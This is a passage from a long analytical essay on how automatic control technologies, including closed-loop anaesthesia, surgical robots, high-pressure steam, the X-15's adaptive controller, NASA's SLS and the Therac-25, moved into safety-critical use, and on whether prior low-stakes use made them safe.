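In 1950, Albert Faulconer and Reginald Bickford, doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, reported a machine that controlled anaesthesia automatically. *The Quest for Anesthetic Depth* (Spittler, Bacon and Perkins, 2002) describes how it worked. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the brain's electrical activity, which weakens as anaesthesia deepens. A circuit added up this signal over time, and whenever the total reached a set amount, a motorised syringe gave one small dose.

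If each dose is 1 mg and a lightly anaesthetised patient's brain produces enough signal for a dose every 5 seconds, the machine gives 12 mg a minute. As the patient goes deeper and the signal weakens, the doses might come every 20 seconds, or 3 mg a minute. The doctors could change the depth of anaesthesia by amplifying the signal more or less.

The machine kept animals anaesthetised for two to three days without human help, and the team tried it on 50 patients having major abdominal surgery. A visiting surgeon found it "most uncanny and dramatic" to watch. Its inventors argued that it could keep the depth of anaesthesia steadier than an anaesthetist could, because brain waves changed many seconds before any visible sign did.

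The machine could not distinguish brain activity from other electrical signals. If interference from equipment in the operating theatre doubled the measured signal, the machine would double the dose, even though the patient was no more awake. Faulconer and Bickford put much of their later effort into reducing interference.

Spittler and colleagues say it is unclear why the machine never caught on. They suggest that it needed constant supervision, and that new muscle relaxants reduced the need for it. The machine kept patients still by anaesthetising them very deeply, but with a muscle relaxant they stay still under lighter anaesthesia.

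A more basic problem is that anaesthetists cannot measure the depth of anaesthesia directly, whereas a laboratory blood test can show whether a glucose sensor is inaccurate. In 1996 the FDA approved a monitor that turns brain waves into a single number, the Bispectral Index (BIS). The index predicts loss of consciousness fairly well, but doctors have reported patients who were aware during surgery despite acceptable readings. Whether a patient moves when cut seems to depend largely on the spinal cord, which electrodes on the scalp do not measure.

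Most later closed-loop trials went well by their own measures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomised 180 surgical patients at three centres and found that automatic adjustment of the anaesthetic propofol controlled BIS better. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* summarises a trial of 242 patients in which an automatic system kept BIS within 10 points of its target for considerably longer than manual control did. *Robotic Anesthesia* reports that a smaller heart-surgery trial, with 22 patients in each group, also found less low blood pressure with automatic control.

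These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. A computer that adjusts the drug continuously should hold a number steadier than a busy person can. That doesn't show that fewer patients die or wake up during surgery, and both events are too rare for trials of this size to detect a difference.

### What regulators have accepted in anaesthesia

Sedasys, which the FDA approved in 2013, largely avoided the problem of measuring depth. Johnson & Johnson designed it to give propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar procedures, which require sedation but not full anaesthesia. It monitored breathing and blood oxygen, and checked whether patients still squeezed a handset when asked to. If a patient seemed too deeply sedated, it reduced or stopped the drug, but only a clinician could increase the dose. Medtronic's 2009 insulin pump could likewise decrease the dose on its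 own but not increase it.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016 because it sold poorly, not because of a safety recall. Anaesthetists had opposed it, and hospitals had to keep someone trained in anaesthesia immediately available, which reduced the savings. Sedasys was on the market for three years, too short a time to build much of a service history.

The FDA has also approved a more modest kind of automation for full anaesthesia. GE HealthCare's Et Control adjusts the gas supply to keep the oxygen and anaesthetic in a patient's exhaled breath at levels the anaesthetist has chosen. Fierce Healthcare's *GE Healthcare gets FDA nod for software that automates anesthesia delivery* dates its European release to 2010, and the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2022) dates its American approval to 17 March 2022. GE HealthCare's *University of Michigan study presentation at ANESTHESIOLOGY 2025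 supports clinical and environmental* (2025) still described it in October 2025 as the "first and only" software of its kind with FDA approval. Et Control holds a gas concentration steady, which a machine can measure well, and leaves the anaesthetist to judge the depth of anaesthesia. Apparently no machine guided by brain waves has American approval yet, 76 years after the Mayo Clinic's trial.

Demand is also weaker than for insulin pumps, because an anaesthetist is in the room anyway and has to stay there in case the machine fails. A person with diabetes has to manage without a doctor overnight, when automatic insulin delivery helps most. Anaesthetists' habits matter as well. In MIT's *Anesthesia technology precisely controls unconsciousness in animal tests*, Emery Brown, an anaesthetist working on a new closed-loop system, says that most of his colleagues have no training in tracking brain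 states.

American guidance on all such devices is recent. The FDA held a workshop on them in 2015 and published *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* in 2023. It covers automatic control of insulin, anaesthesia, ventilation and blood pressure. The FDA advises manufacturers to study how much the response to a treatment varies between patients, and within one patient over time, and to design a "fallback mode" for when the device detects a fault. Such protection matters because software faults can kill, as the Therac-25 radiation machine showed in the 1980s.

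The fallback is often a clinician, and the guidance warns that automation can make clinicians worse at taking over. They may check the machine less often, lose track of the patient's condition or forget skills they no longer practise. The guidance is not binding, and for machine-learning algorithms it only advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency.

### Surgical robots

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961. In 1985, 24 years later, surgeons in California used an industrial arm for a brain biopsy. The arm held a guide at the position and angle calculated from a scan, and the surgeon pushed the needle through the guide. The robot's job was to move to an exact position and stay there, which factory robots do well.

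The FDA cleared the da Vinci robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000, 39 years after the General Motors robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. Controllers in the arms keep the instruments where the surgeon wants them, but the surgeon watches the result and decides what to do next. If the robot fails, the team can usually finish the operation by another method.

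*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations from 2007 to 2013 alone, so the vast majority went well.

| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
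|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks, or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved unintentionally or didn't respond properly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the video image | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Some reports fall into more than one row. Only nine of the 144 deaths were in reports that described a malfunction, so the robot did not necessarily cause them all. In the reports through 2012 that the team reviewed by hand, about a third of the deaths were due to the ordinary risks of surgery, and most of the reports gave little or no information about the cause. In 780 cases surgeons switched to a different method, often because of a system error or a video fault. Switching worked, but it made the operation longer.

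More experience with robotic surgery did not visibly reduce the rate of harm. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 to 2013. The overall malfunction rate fell after 2006, but the rates of sparking and broken instruments stayed roughly level until reports of broken instruments jumped in 2012. Reported deaths varied widely by type of surgery, from fewer than 6 per 100,000 operations in gynaecology, urology and general surgery to 52 in operations on the heart, chest, head and neck. Operations in the latter group are more dangerous with or without a robot, and surgeons had less practice doing them robotically.

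All these figures depend on reports to the FDA. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily, but only 2% of the reports came that way. The other 98% came from manufacturers and distributors, who must report problems but may never hear about one that a surgeon dealt with on the spot. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat the counts as minimums.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. If hospitals reported one malfunction in ten one year and one in five the next, the recorded rate would double even if the robots malfunctioned just as often. Something like this probably happened in 2012 and 2013, when the total rate of reports rose to about 1,000 per 100,000 operations, from an average of about 550 in 2004–2011. In those years the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and the press took an interest in robotic surgery. The reports also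 do not cover similar patients who had the same operations without a robot, so they cannot be used to tell whether the robots made surgery safer.

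## Why were the lags long, and was low-stakes use the reason for safety?

Nine of the cases so far began in industry. Their lags range from 7 to 77 years, with a median of 33. The cases in the last four rows of the table were not used in industry first, so their lags start from some other event.

| Technology and role | First industrial use | Accepted in the role | Lag (years) | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
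| Fuzzy control, subway trains | about 1980 | 1987 | 7 | separate speed protection, driver |
| PLCs, emergency shutdown | 1969 | 1986 | 17 | plant shuts down |
| Digital computers, railway signalling | 1959 | 1978 | 19 | signals turn red |
| Digital computers, airliner flight control | 1959 | 1988 | 29 | other computers, two mechanical links |
| PLCs, emergency stops on US machines | 1969 | 2002 | 33 | machine stops |
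| Robots, keyhole surgery | 1961 | 2000 | 39 | surgeon uses another method |
| Model predictive control, car engines | 1973 | 2018 | 45 | driver brakes |
| Model predictive control, insulin pumps | 1973 | 2019 | 46 | user |
| PID control, insulin pumps | 1939 | 2016 | 77 | user, dose limits |
| Kalman filter, flight around the Moon | none (published 1960) | 1968 | 8 | ground tracking, crew |
| Autopilots, airliners | none (shown in Paris 1914) | mid-1930s | about 20 | pilot |
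| Anti-lock brakes, cars | none (aircraft 1952) | 1978 | 26 | ordinary brakes |
| Automatic landing in fog | none (research from 1945) | 1972 | 27 | two other channels |

"Accepted" is looser than "certified", since some of these dates mark only a first sale or first service. The PID row applies only to medicine, because airliners used PID loops well before 2016.

Counting from invention (1922 for PID, 1968 for the PLC, 1974 for fuzzy control) raises the median of the nine lags by only one year, to 34. Five of the nine also have a date for the first known attempt in the new field: Kadish's insulin loop in 1963, NASA's F-8 in 1972, the brain biopsy in 1985, Ford's engine work in the early 1990s and the first safety PLC for machinery in 1994. Counting from those dates lowers the median for the five from 39 years to 16. As far as the records show, about half of the time in these lags passed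 before anybody tried the technology in its new field.

### How long ordinary development takes

New technology matures slowly even when nobody's life depends on it. NASA rates progress on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. At level 1 somebody has observed a basic principle, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in real missions. In the 1990s NASA analysts asked colleagues how long 19 aeronautical technologies had spent at each level. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reprints the answers.

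Twelve of the 19 technologies have figures through level 9. They took a median of about 14 years to get there from level 1, including roughly 5 after the working prototype. An airport traffic tool took 3.4 years. The tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, took 47, including 22 to get from level 5 to level 6.

A technology that moved quickly through the laboratory was no more likely to move quickly afterwards. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because it passes from researchers to people who build operational systems after level 6. Twelve technologies are too few to be sure, and some interviewees could not remember the exact times.

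*It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) gives 22.7 years as the time GPS took to go from the first observation to proven operation. But the first observation, of Sputnik's radio signal, was in 1957, and GPS reached full operation in 1995, nearly 38 years later. The 22.7-year figure presumably leaves out gaps between the steps.

They compare GPS with a car feature that had no safety role, Ford's voice controls, which let a driver work the windows and radio by speaking. The controls were in early development in 1983 and reached Jaguars in the 1999 model year. For the first ten years, Ford was waiting partly for faster processors and cheap memory, and partly for evidence that customers wanted the feature. If voice controls took 16 years to reach cars, we don't need safety concerns to explain a 17-year lag for an emergency shutdown system. However, the two lags have different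 starting points, because readiness levels are measured from an idea, while most of the lags above are measured from a product already in use in a factory.

Crépin and colleagues also found that technologies for stabilising leftover nuclear-weapons material, developed for the US Department of Energy, moved between maturity levels about as fast as NASA's. The Department used its own maturity scores, so the researchers tried 33 ways of converting them into NASA's levels. One of their reasons for rejecting a method was that its results looked too unlike NASA's, so some agreement was guaranteed and the finding is weaker evidence than it sounds.

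Across 27 nuclear assessments, the median time left before operation was only about two years. The assessments covered one-of-a-kind prototypes, and a safety review cleared each prototype without the performance testing usual for mass-produced products. Although the setting was dangerous, a mistake in one prototype would not have been repeated in thousands of copies.

### Four explanations

Waiting for hardware or sensors explains the lag well in five of the thirteen rows. Both kinds of insulin pump needed an accurate glucose sensor, General Motors' engines needed faster computers, and anti-lock brakes in cars needed integrated circuits. Automatic landing also needed new sensors because the existing radio beams were not accurate enough for the final stage, as Charnley explains in *Blind Landing*.

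But engineers sometimes changed the mathematics instead of waiting for better hardware. Small computers kept too few digits for the Kalman filter, which works with variances (squared errors). If one error is a million times another, their variances differ by a factor of a trillion, and rounding can erase the smaller one or even produce a negative variance, which is impossible. McGee and Schmidt describe the remedy, a version of the filter that works with square roots and so needs about half as many digits. Hardware also doesn't explain the 33-year lag for emergency stops on machines, since PLCs were already used for some safety work in the 1970s.

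Missing theory does worse. Bissell dates the standard test for stability to the late nineteenth century, when Routh and Hurwitz found it independently. Minorsky applied it to steering in 1922. In the notation used earlier for PID, a ship under all three terms is stable if the gains are positive and

(B + k × Kd) × Kp > A × Ki

where A is the ship's inertia, B is the water's resistance to turning and k is the strength of the rudder. Suppose A is 10, B and k are 1, and Kp is 2. With no derivative term, the left side is 2, so Ki must stay below 0.2. With Kd at 4, the left side is 10 and Ki can go up to 1, which removes a steady error five times as fast. Minorsky even worked out what small delays in the signals would do. All this was in print 17 years before a factory could buy a controller with three adjustable terms, and 94 years before the insulin pump.

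Engineers often managed without theory. The Sperry Company sold its ship autopilot for years before anyone published an analysis of it. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* recounts that Minorsky showed in 1937 that Sperry's "dodge" was a way of responding to acceleration. Refineries ran predictive controllers without using the available stability guarantees, and fuzzy control, whose rules came from experienced operators instead of equations, has the shortest lag in the table. Theory probably did speed up adoption of the Kalman filter, because the physics of a spacecraft's path is well known. Theory may also explain part of the trouble with adaptive control, which has no row of its own in the table.

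PLCs took 17 years to reach safety use in chemical plants and 33 to reach emergency stops on American machines, and missing standards account for much of the difference. In the other cases, the standard usually came after the technology. HIMA had its certificate 12 years before IEC 61508, British officials were still drafting their rules for automatic landing as it developed, and the FDA issued its guidance on closed-loop devices seven years after it approved the first pump. Steering without a mechanical link was an exception, since European rules allowed it for years before carmakers sold it.

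Certification can play only a small part in the lag, as three technologies that NASA studied show. *Total Technology Readiness Level*, by Yu, Wahls and colleagues, describes how each reached readiness level 6 in flight tests and then stalled.

- Riblets are fine grooves on an aircraft's skin that reduce drag. NASA tested them on a Learjet in 1986, but the plastic film that carried them raised problems of wear and maintenance. In 2021 Lufthansa Technik and BASF announced a version for a fleet of freighters from 2022, 36 years after the Learjet.
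- Coatings that keep insects from sticking to a wing flew on a Boeing 757 in 2015. They were awkward to install and maintain, and they changed the colour of the wing, which matters to an airline with a livery.
- Active flow control blows air over the tail so that a smaller tail will do. It flew on the same 757. Here Yu and colleagues do mention certification, along with manufacturing and fitting the equipment into an aircraft.

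So certification was an obstacle for one of the three, and not the only one.

The remaining explanation, and the closest to the idea of a maturing period, is that engineers needed time to gather service history. This fits automatic landing, where regulators approved the Trident for lower visibility in steps from 1968 to 1975, and the last seven years before the first automatic insulin pump, when the algorithm gradually gained authority. It fits model predictive control poorly. Industry had more than 4,600 applications of that method by 1999, yet it took about two more decades to reach cars and insulin pumps, while fuzzy control went from cement kilns to a subway in about seven years. If the lags reflected the time needed to collect evidence, model predictive control should have been faster, since it had thousands of installations.

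A simpler reason, not covered by the four, is that people often didn't want the technology yet. Sailors opposed automatic steering, carmakers turned down stability control at first, and ordinary controllers ran engines well enough. I think this lack of demand mattered at least as much as standards or theory, although it is harder to date than the arrival of a sensor.

### Did low-stakes use come first?

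Some control engineering began in dangerous work and reached factories later. Bissell writes that nineteenth-century engineers first developed servomechanisms, which move something heavy to a commanded position, for steering ships, and that the demands of gun control later drove much of the theory. Navies' interest in steering also came from gunnery, because the range of naval guns had grown and a ship that swung from side to side spoiled the aim. Minorsky's first trials on the *New Mexico* lasted only a few minutes because the battleship was on fleet manoeuvres.

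Other control technologies also had early uses where failure could be dangerous. Autopilots and anti-lock brakes both began in aircraft. According to the summary of *An interview with…Sir John Charnley on blind landing*, the British blind-landing unit did purely military work when Charnley took it over, and he helped extend that work from V-bombers to airliners. Grewal and Andrews (2010) point out in *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Aerospace 1960 to the Present* that NASA had to prove the Kalman filter reliable before using it at all, because astronauts' lives depended on it.

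Military programmes could also move faster than any airline would have accepted. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of U.S. Air Force Preacquisition Technology Development* (2011) notes that the U-2 spy plane flew 18 months after it was ordered and was operational nine months later. The more radical SR-71 took less than three years from contract to operational service. Aircraft developers could work by "fly-fix-fly", finding a fault in the air and correcting it before the next flight. Spacecraft developers rarely had that chance, which is why NASA invented the readiness scale.

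These early uses all had limited exposure. There were few copies, and the people at risk were trained and had accepted the danger. A test pilot's death is hardly low stakes, but it differs from the death of a passenger who didn't know the system was new. The premise fits the history better if it refers to *public* exposure, because most of these technologies were used for some years before ordinary people depended on them. The Royal Air Force's 10,000 automatic landings fit that version. The Kalman filter still doesn't, because it had only been simulated and studied before Apollo 8 launched.

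### Did it make the technologies safe?

The case for a maturing period usually runs like this:

1. Technologies that were mature when they took on a safety-critical role failed less than immature ones.
2. The mature ones had spent years in low-stakes use.
3. Therefore low-stakes use made them safe.

The best-known evidence for the first premise is GAO's *Best Practices*, a 1999 report from the US Congress's audit office. It examined 23 technologies and concluded that products did better when their technology was mature before product development began. But it judged products by whether they were on time and within budget, not by whether they were safe. GAO also got its maturity ratings by asking managers how mature their technologies had been at the start. Managers who know that a project went badly may well remember its technology as immature.

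The statistical evidence is also weak. El-Khoury and Kenley cite published studies in which readiness levels explained about 90% of the variation in outcomes such as cost and delay. When a critic named Conrow redid some of the calculations, he got 2%, 26% and 52%.

In the table, longer lags did not go with safer use either. American truck makers fitted anti-lock brakes 23 years after aircraft had them, and a large share of the devices malfunctioned. Surgical robots followed 39 years of industrial robotics, and reported injuries and deaths still did not fall with experience. The Kalman filter went into safety-critical use after eight years and worked. These cases are too few and too different to show that waiting is useless, but they do rule out using the length of a lag as a measure of safety.

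Even if both premises were true, the safety could have come from something else, such as simplicity, since older devices tend to be simpler. A safety circuit with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has about a million possible input combinations, and a machine that tries 1,000 a second can test them all in under 20 minutes. Such a circuit can be safe before it has ever been used. With 64 inputs, the same test would take more than 500 million years.

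Backups are a bigger problem for the argument, since every row of the table has one. If one controller fails ten times as often as another, but its backup misses a tenth as large a share of the failures, the two will have the same accident record. A good service record is therefore evidence about the controller and its backup together. The same applies to the factory years. Bennett explains that in plants with bypass valves, people handled large changes in load by adjusting the bypass by hand, so the early controllers built up their good record on small disturbances.

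Regulators improved over the same decades. A PLC maker seeking certification had no general international standard to follow in 1986, but after 1998 it could be assessed against IEC 61508. A technology with a long lag reaches safety-critical use later, so it tends to face a stricter examination, which would make it safer even if nobody had used it in the meantime.

Then there are the technologies that disappeared. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that NASA's data include only those that reached level 6 or 9. Imagine 100 technologies, 20 of which have a hidden dangerous flaw, and suppose that each year of factory use exposes a tenth of the remaining flawed ones, which their makers then abandon. After 20 years,

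20 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 2.4

flawed technologies are left beside the 80 sound ones. The dangerous share has fallen from 20% to about 3%, although nobody has improved anything. That is still a benefit of low-stakes use, but it depends on somebody who notices the flaws and is willing to give up on the product, and years of use guarantee neither.

The most convincing evidence that low-stakes use improved safety comes from individual faults. The diaphragms in Foxboro's controller broke in a refinery, and the next design used bellows that could survive the flexing. NASA's F-8 exposed a hardware fault in the type of computer that the Space Shuttle would use. Each case links a specific fault to where it appeared and what engineers learned from it, which a correlation between lags and accidents could not do even with a much longer table.

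These faults carried over because the parts behaved much the same way in both settings. Metal that cracks from repeated bending in one refinery will crack in another. But pilots' experience with anti-lock brakes was a much poorer guide to how motorists would use them.

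## What happened when the maturing period was short or did not carry over?

Software with years of use behind it gave radiotherapy patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and destroyed a rocket in 1996. In both cases engineers had moved the software to a new machine, where its good record was only weak evidence that it was safe. By contrast, people depended on high-pressure steam engines and the adaptive controller of the X-15 research aircraft before anyone had much experience with them.

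### High-pressure steam

Steam engines had been in use for about a century before steam pressures rose sharply. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, recounts this history in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton kept their boilers at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power for the money, but Watt thought the danger of explosion too great. Their patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. Their first widespread use was on steamboats full of passengers, so these engines had almost no maturing period.

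The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

If a boiler's radius is 100 times the thickness of its wall, steam at 10 psi puts a stress of 1,000 psi on the metal, and steam at 100 psi puts 10,000 psi on it. If rust eats away half the wall's thickness, the stress at 100 psi doubles to 20,000 psi. A poor seam or a rusty patch that did no harm for years at low pressure could therefore give way at high pressure, and engineers had little warning of this from a century of using low-pressure engines.

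The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Engineers had added a safety valve that let out steam when the pressure got too high and a lead plug that was supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler. They had also assumed that careful, competent people would run it, but many operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices.

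Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a bill on steamboat boilers, said that he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked whether the machinery was in good order. This was weak evidence that steamboats were safe, because most of the people who died on them could have said the same before their last trip.

Early laws in both countries compensated victims' families but set no criteria for inspecting boilers, and they did not reduce the number of explosions. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law, which created the first US agency to regulate private business, and steamboat accidents became less frequent but did not stop. In 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded, killing an estimated 1,500 to 1,900 people, according to *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). That is more than half the number killed in the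 233 earlier explosions combined.

The 1852 law also did not cover locomotives and factory boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards since the late nineteenth century. The United States had about twice as many people, so an American was roughly 14 times as likely to die this way. Both countries had used high-pressure steam for a century by then, so time alone had not made it safe.

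Leveson argues that people adopted high-pressure steam faster than they learned how boilers work, and she sees the same pattern in software. She contrasts two computerised shutdown systems for nuclear reactors. Ontario Hydro's had about 6,000 lines of very simple code, which engineers could check by mathematical methods as well as by testing. The one then under review for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines, too many to check that way.

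Her own chronology weakens the thesis a little. Steamboat accidents fell after 1852, although engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after the middle of the century. Inspection and enforcement evidently achieved a lot with incomplete science. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had already spent six years studying explosions and had disproved several popular theories about them. Sizewell B has also run since 1995 without a nuclear accident, though a simpler hardwired system backs up its computers.

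### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces were very effective in dense air at high speed but had almost no effect at the top of a climb, so a controller with one fixed setting would be too weak for part of the flight or too strong for another. Two of the three X-15s let the pilot choose between settings. The third had a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain (how strongly it responded to a given error).

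NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked:

1. The pilot moved the stick to ask for a rate of rotation, such as pitching up at 5 degrees per second.
2. A simple model calculated how an ideal aircraft would respond.
3. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the ideal one, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.
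4. A filter picked out the small, rapid oscillation that appears when the gain gets close to the limit of stability.
5. If the oscillation was smaller than a preset size, the controller raised the gain. If it was larger, the controller lowered the gain.

The last two steps amount to calculating

y = size of the oscillation − threshold

and changing the gain in the opposite direction to y. Suppose the threshold is 1 degree. High up, where the surfaces do little, the oscillation might be 0.2 degrees. Then y is −0.8, and the gain rises. As the aircraft descends into thicker air, the same gain moves it much more, the oscillation grows to 1.5 degrees, y becomes +0.5 and the gain falls.

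An engineer running the Ziegler-Nichols test in a chemical plant finds the critical gain once and then lowers the gain, whereas the MH-96 searched for the critical gain throughout the flight and was designed to operate at it.

The X-15's control system often set the gain wrongly. During a descent, slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation that should have made the system lower the gain, so the gain stayed at its maximum for too long. Electrical noise and sharp stick movements could push the gain too low. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and on two flights it briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available movement.

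Air Force studies had shown in 1956 that such a controller was feasible, and test pilots had tried early versions on two types of fighter. The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights, each lasting about 12 minutes on average after release from the bomber that carried the X-15 up. Its entire service history on the aircraft was therefore about

65 × 12 minutes = 13 hours

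including the flight that killed its pilot. The components themselves were reliable, with only two persistent failures that affected performance in the 65 flights. Pilots liked the controller too, and preferred it to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and on the way back in.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to climb to about 76 km and carry out several experiments, one of which used a motor-driven probe in a pod on the right wingtip. The probe had already flown without trouble at lower altitudes, so the team considered it acceptable at any altitude (NASA, 2015). Nobody knew that its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage part. Electricity jumps gaps more easily in thin air, and at about 27 km the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system.

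The times below come from slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The probe's motor begins to arc |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1 min 27 s | Adams switches the attitude display to its second mode |
| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins rocking the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
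| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller starts driving the control surfaces rapidly back and forth |
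| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Ground controllers saw their data become erratic a minute into the flight but kept telling Adams that all was well. Fifteen seconds after he reported losing the dampers, they told him he was "looking real good". Two seconds after he reported the spin, they asked him to put away an experiment and turn on a camera.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

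### Was the controller to blame?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky mainly blame the controller for the accident. They built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, departed from its path near the peak and went into a spin, and the controller's gain began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that is provably stable under stated assumptions, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

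That is a strong conclusion to draw from this simulation. The 80% figure was their assumption about what the electrical fault did, and they worked from the radio transcript because they had no recorded data from the crash. Their simulated pilot was a PID loop, which cannot misread an instrument, and unlike Adams, it never recovered from the spin. The simulation can show that a better controller would cope with a damaged tail, but not that Adams's tail was damaged. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and says the controller "might have" led to the crash.

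NASA's later reanalysis spread the blame much more widely. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data and examined the electrical power and the instruments as well as the controller. According to Barshi and colleagues, the arcing motor started the accident, and management was at fault for not requiring tests of experimental equipment at altitude. During the disturbance, Adams had no reliable control and very probably could not tell that he had lost it.

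The display made matters worse because its needles meant different things in its two modes, and nothing on it showed which mode was on. Late in the flight, Adams made corrections that fit the normal mode, although he had switched to the other one. He also forgot to disengage the adaptive controller when he took over by hand, while his workload was extremely high. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had called off the mission once they saw the warnings.

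NASA's team also concluded that the controller's oscillation broke up the aircraft, and that this would probably not have happened had Adams switched the controller off. The two accounts differ over how the X-15 came to be diving upside down at nearly five times the speed of sound, and NASA's has better evidence on that point. The MH-96 was still partly at fault in NASA's account, and its tendency to oscillate at high gain was already known before the flight. A gain limit, or an automatic switch-off when the pilot took over, might have given Adams more than 17 seconds to pull out.

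Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket* reports that NASA put an attitude display in the control room after the accident, and that the accident board recommended screening pilots for vertigo. The remaining X-15s made eight more flights.

### Adaptive control on a rocket for astronauts

Adaptive control next entered NASA's plans for crewed rockets in 2008, as an addition to the Ares I controller. It eventually went into the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for NASA's new Moon missions. One motive was that more advanced guidance and control might have prevented about 41% of the reusable launch vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002 that began in other subsystems, according to a review cited in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control on NASA's Space Launch* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023).

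The SLS design borrowed the X-15's way of detecting oscillation but used it much more cautiously. An ordinary PID controller, with settings that follow a fixed schedule, flies the rocket. The adaptive part only multiplies that controller's commands by a factor

k = 1 + sluggishness term − oscillation term

If the rocket responds exactly as expected, both terms are close to zero and k stays at 1. If it is slow to follow commands, the first term might grow to 0.4 and raise k to 1.4. If the structure then starts to shake, the second term might grow to 0.6 and lower k to 0.8. In early versions, k had to stay between 0.5 and 2. The MH-96 searched for the edge of stability on every flight, while the SLS controller changes little unless something is wrong.

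Engineers tested the adaptive controller in 2013 on a piloted F/A-18, which imitated the slow movements of the much larger rocket on more than 100 simulated ascents. The controller then flew on the uncrewed Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022, 55 years after Adams's death, and worked as intended. Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, which NASA launched on 1 April 2026. It was the first SLS flight with people aboard, as *NASA’s SLS (Space Launch System) Rocket Ready for Artemis II Lunar Mission* had said it would be. The adaptive part is part of the rocket's standard control system, so it was presumably on during that launch too.

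### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in 1982. It could treat a patient directly with an electron beam, or fire a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on while the target was not in its path, the patient received an enormous overdose.

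An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong position. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and had software do the checking, reusing much of its code from the older machine. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, explains that the same software flaws had been present in the Therac-20 but could not hurt anyone because of the hardware.

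Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents in detail in 1993. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. If the operator finished the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, the software missed part of the change. Beginners typed too slowly to trigger the fault, but a few weeks of practice made an operator fast enough, so in this case experience made an accident more likely.

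Another fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. During set-up the software repeatedly added 1 to a number, and any value other than zero told it to check the turntable. The number occupied a single byte, which can count only from 0 to 255:

255 + 1 → 0

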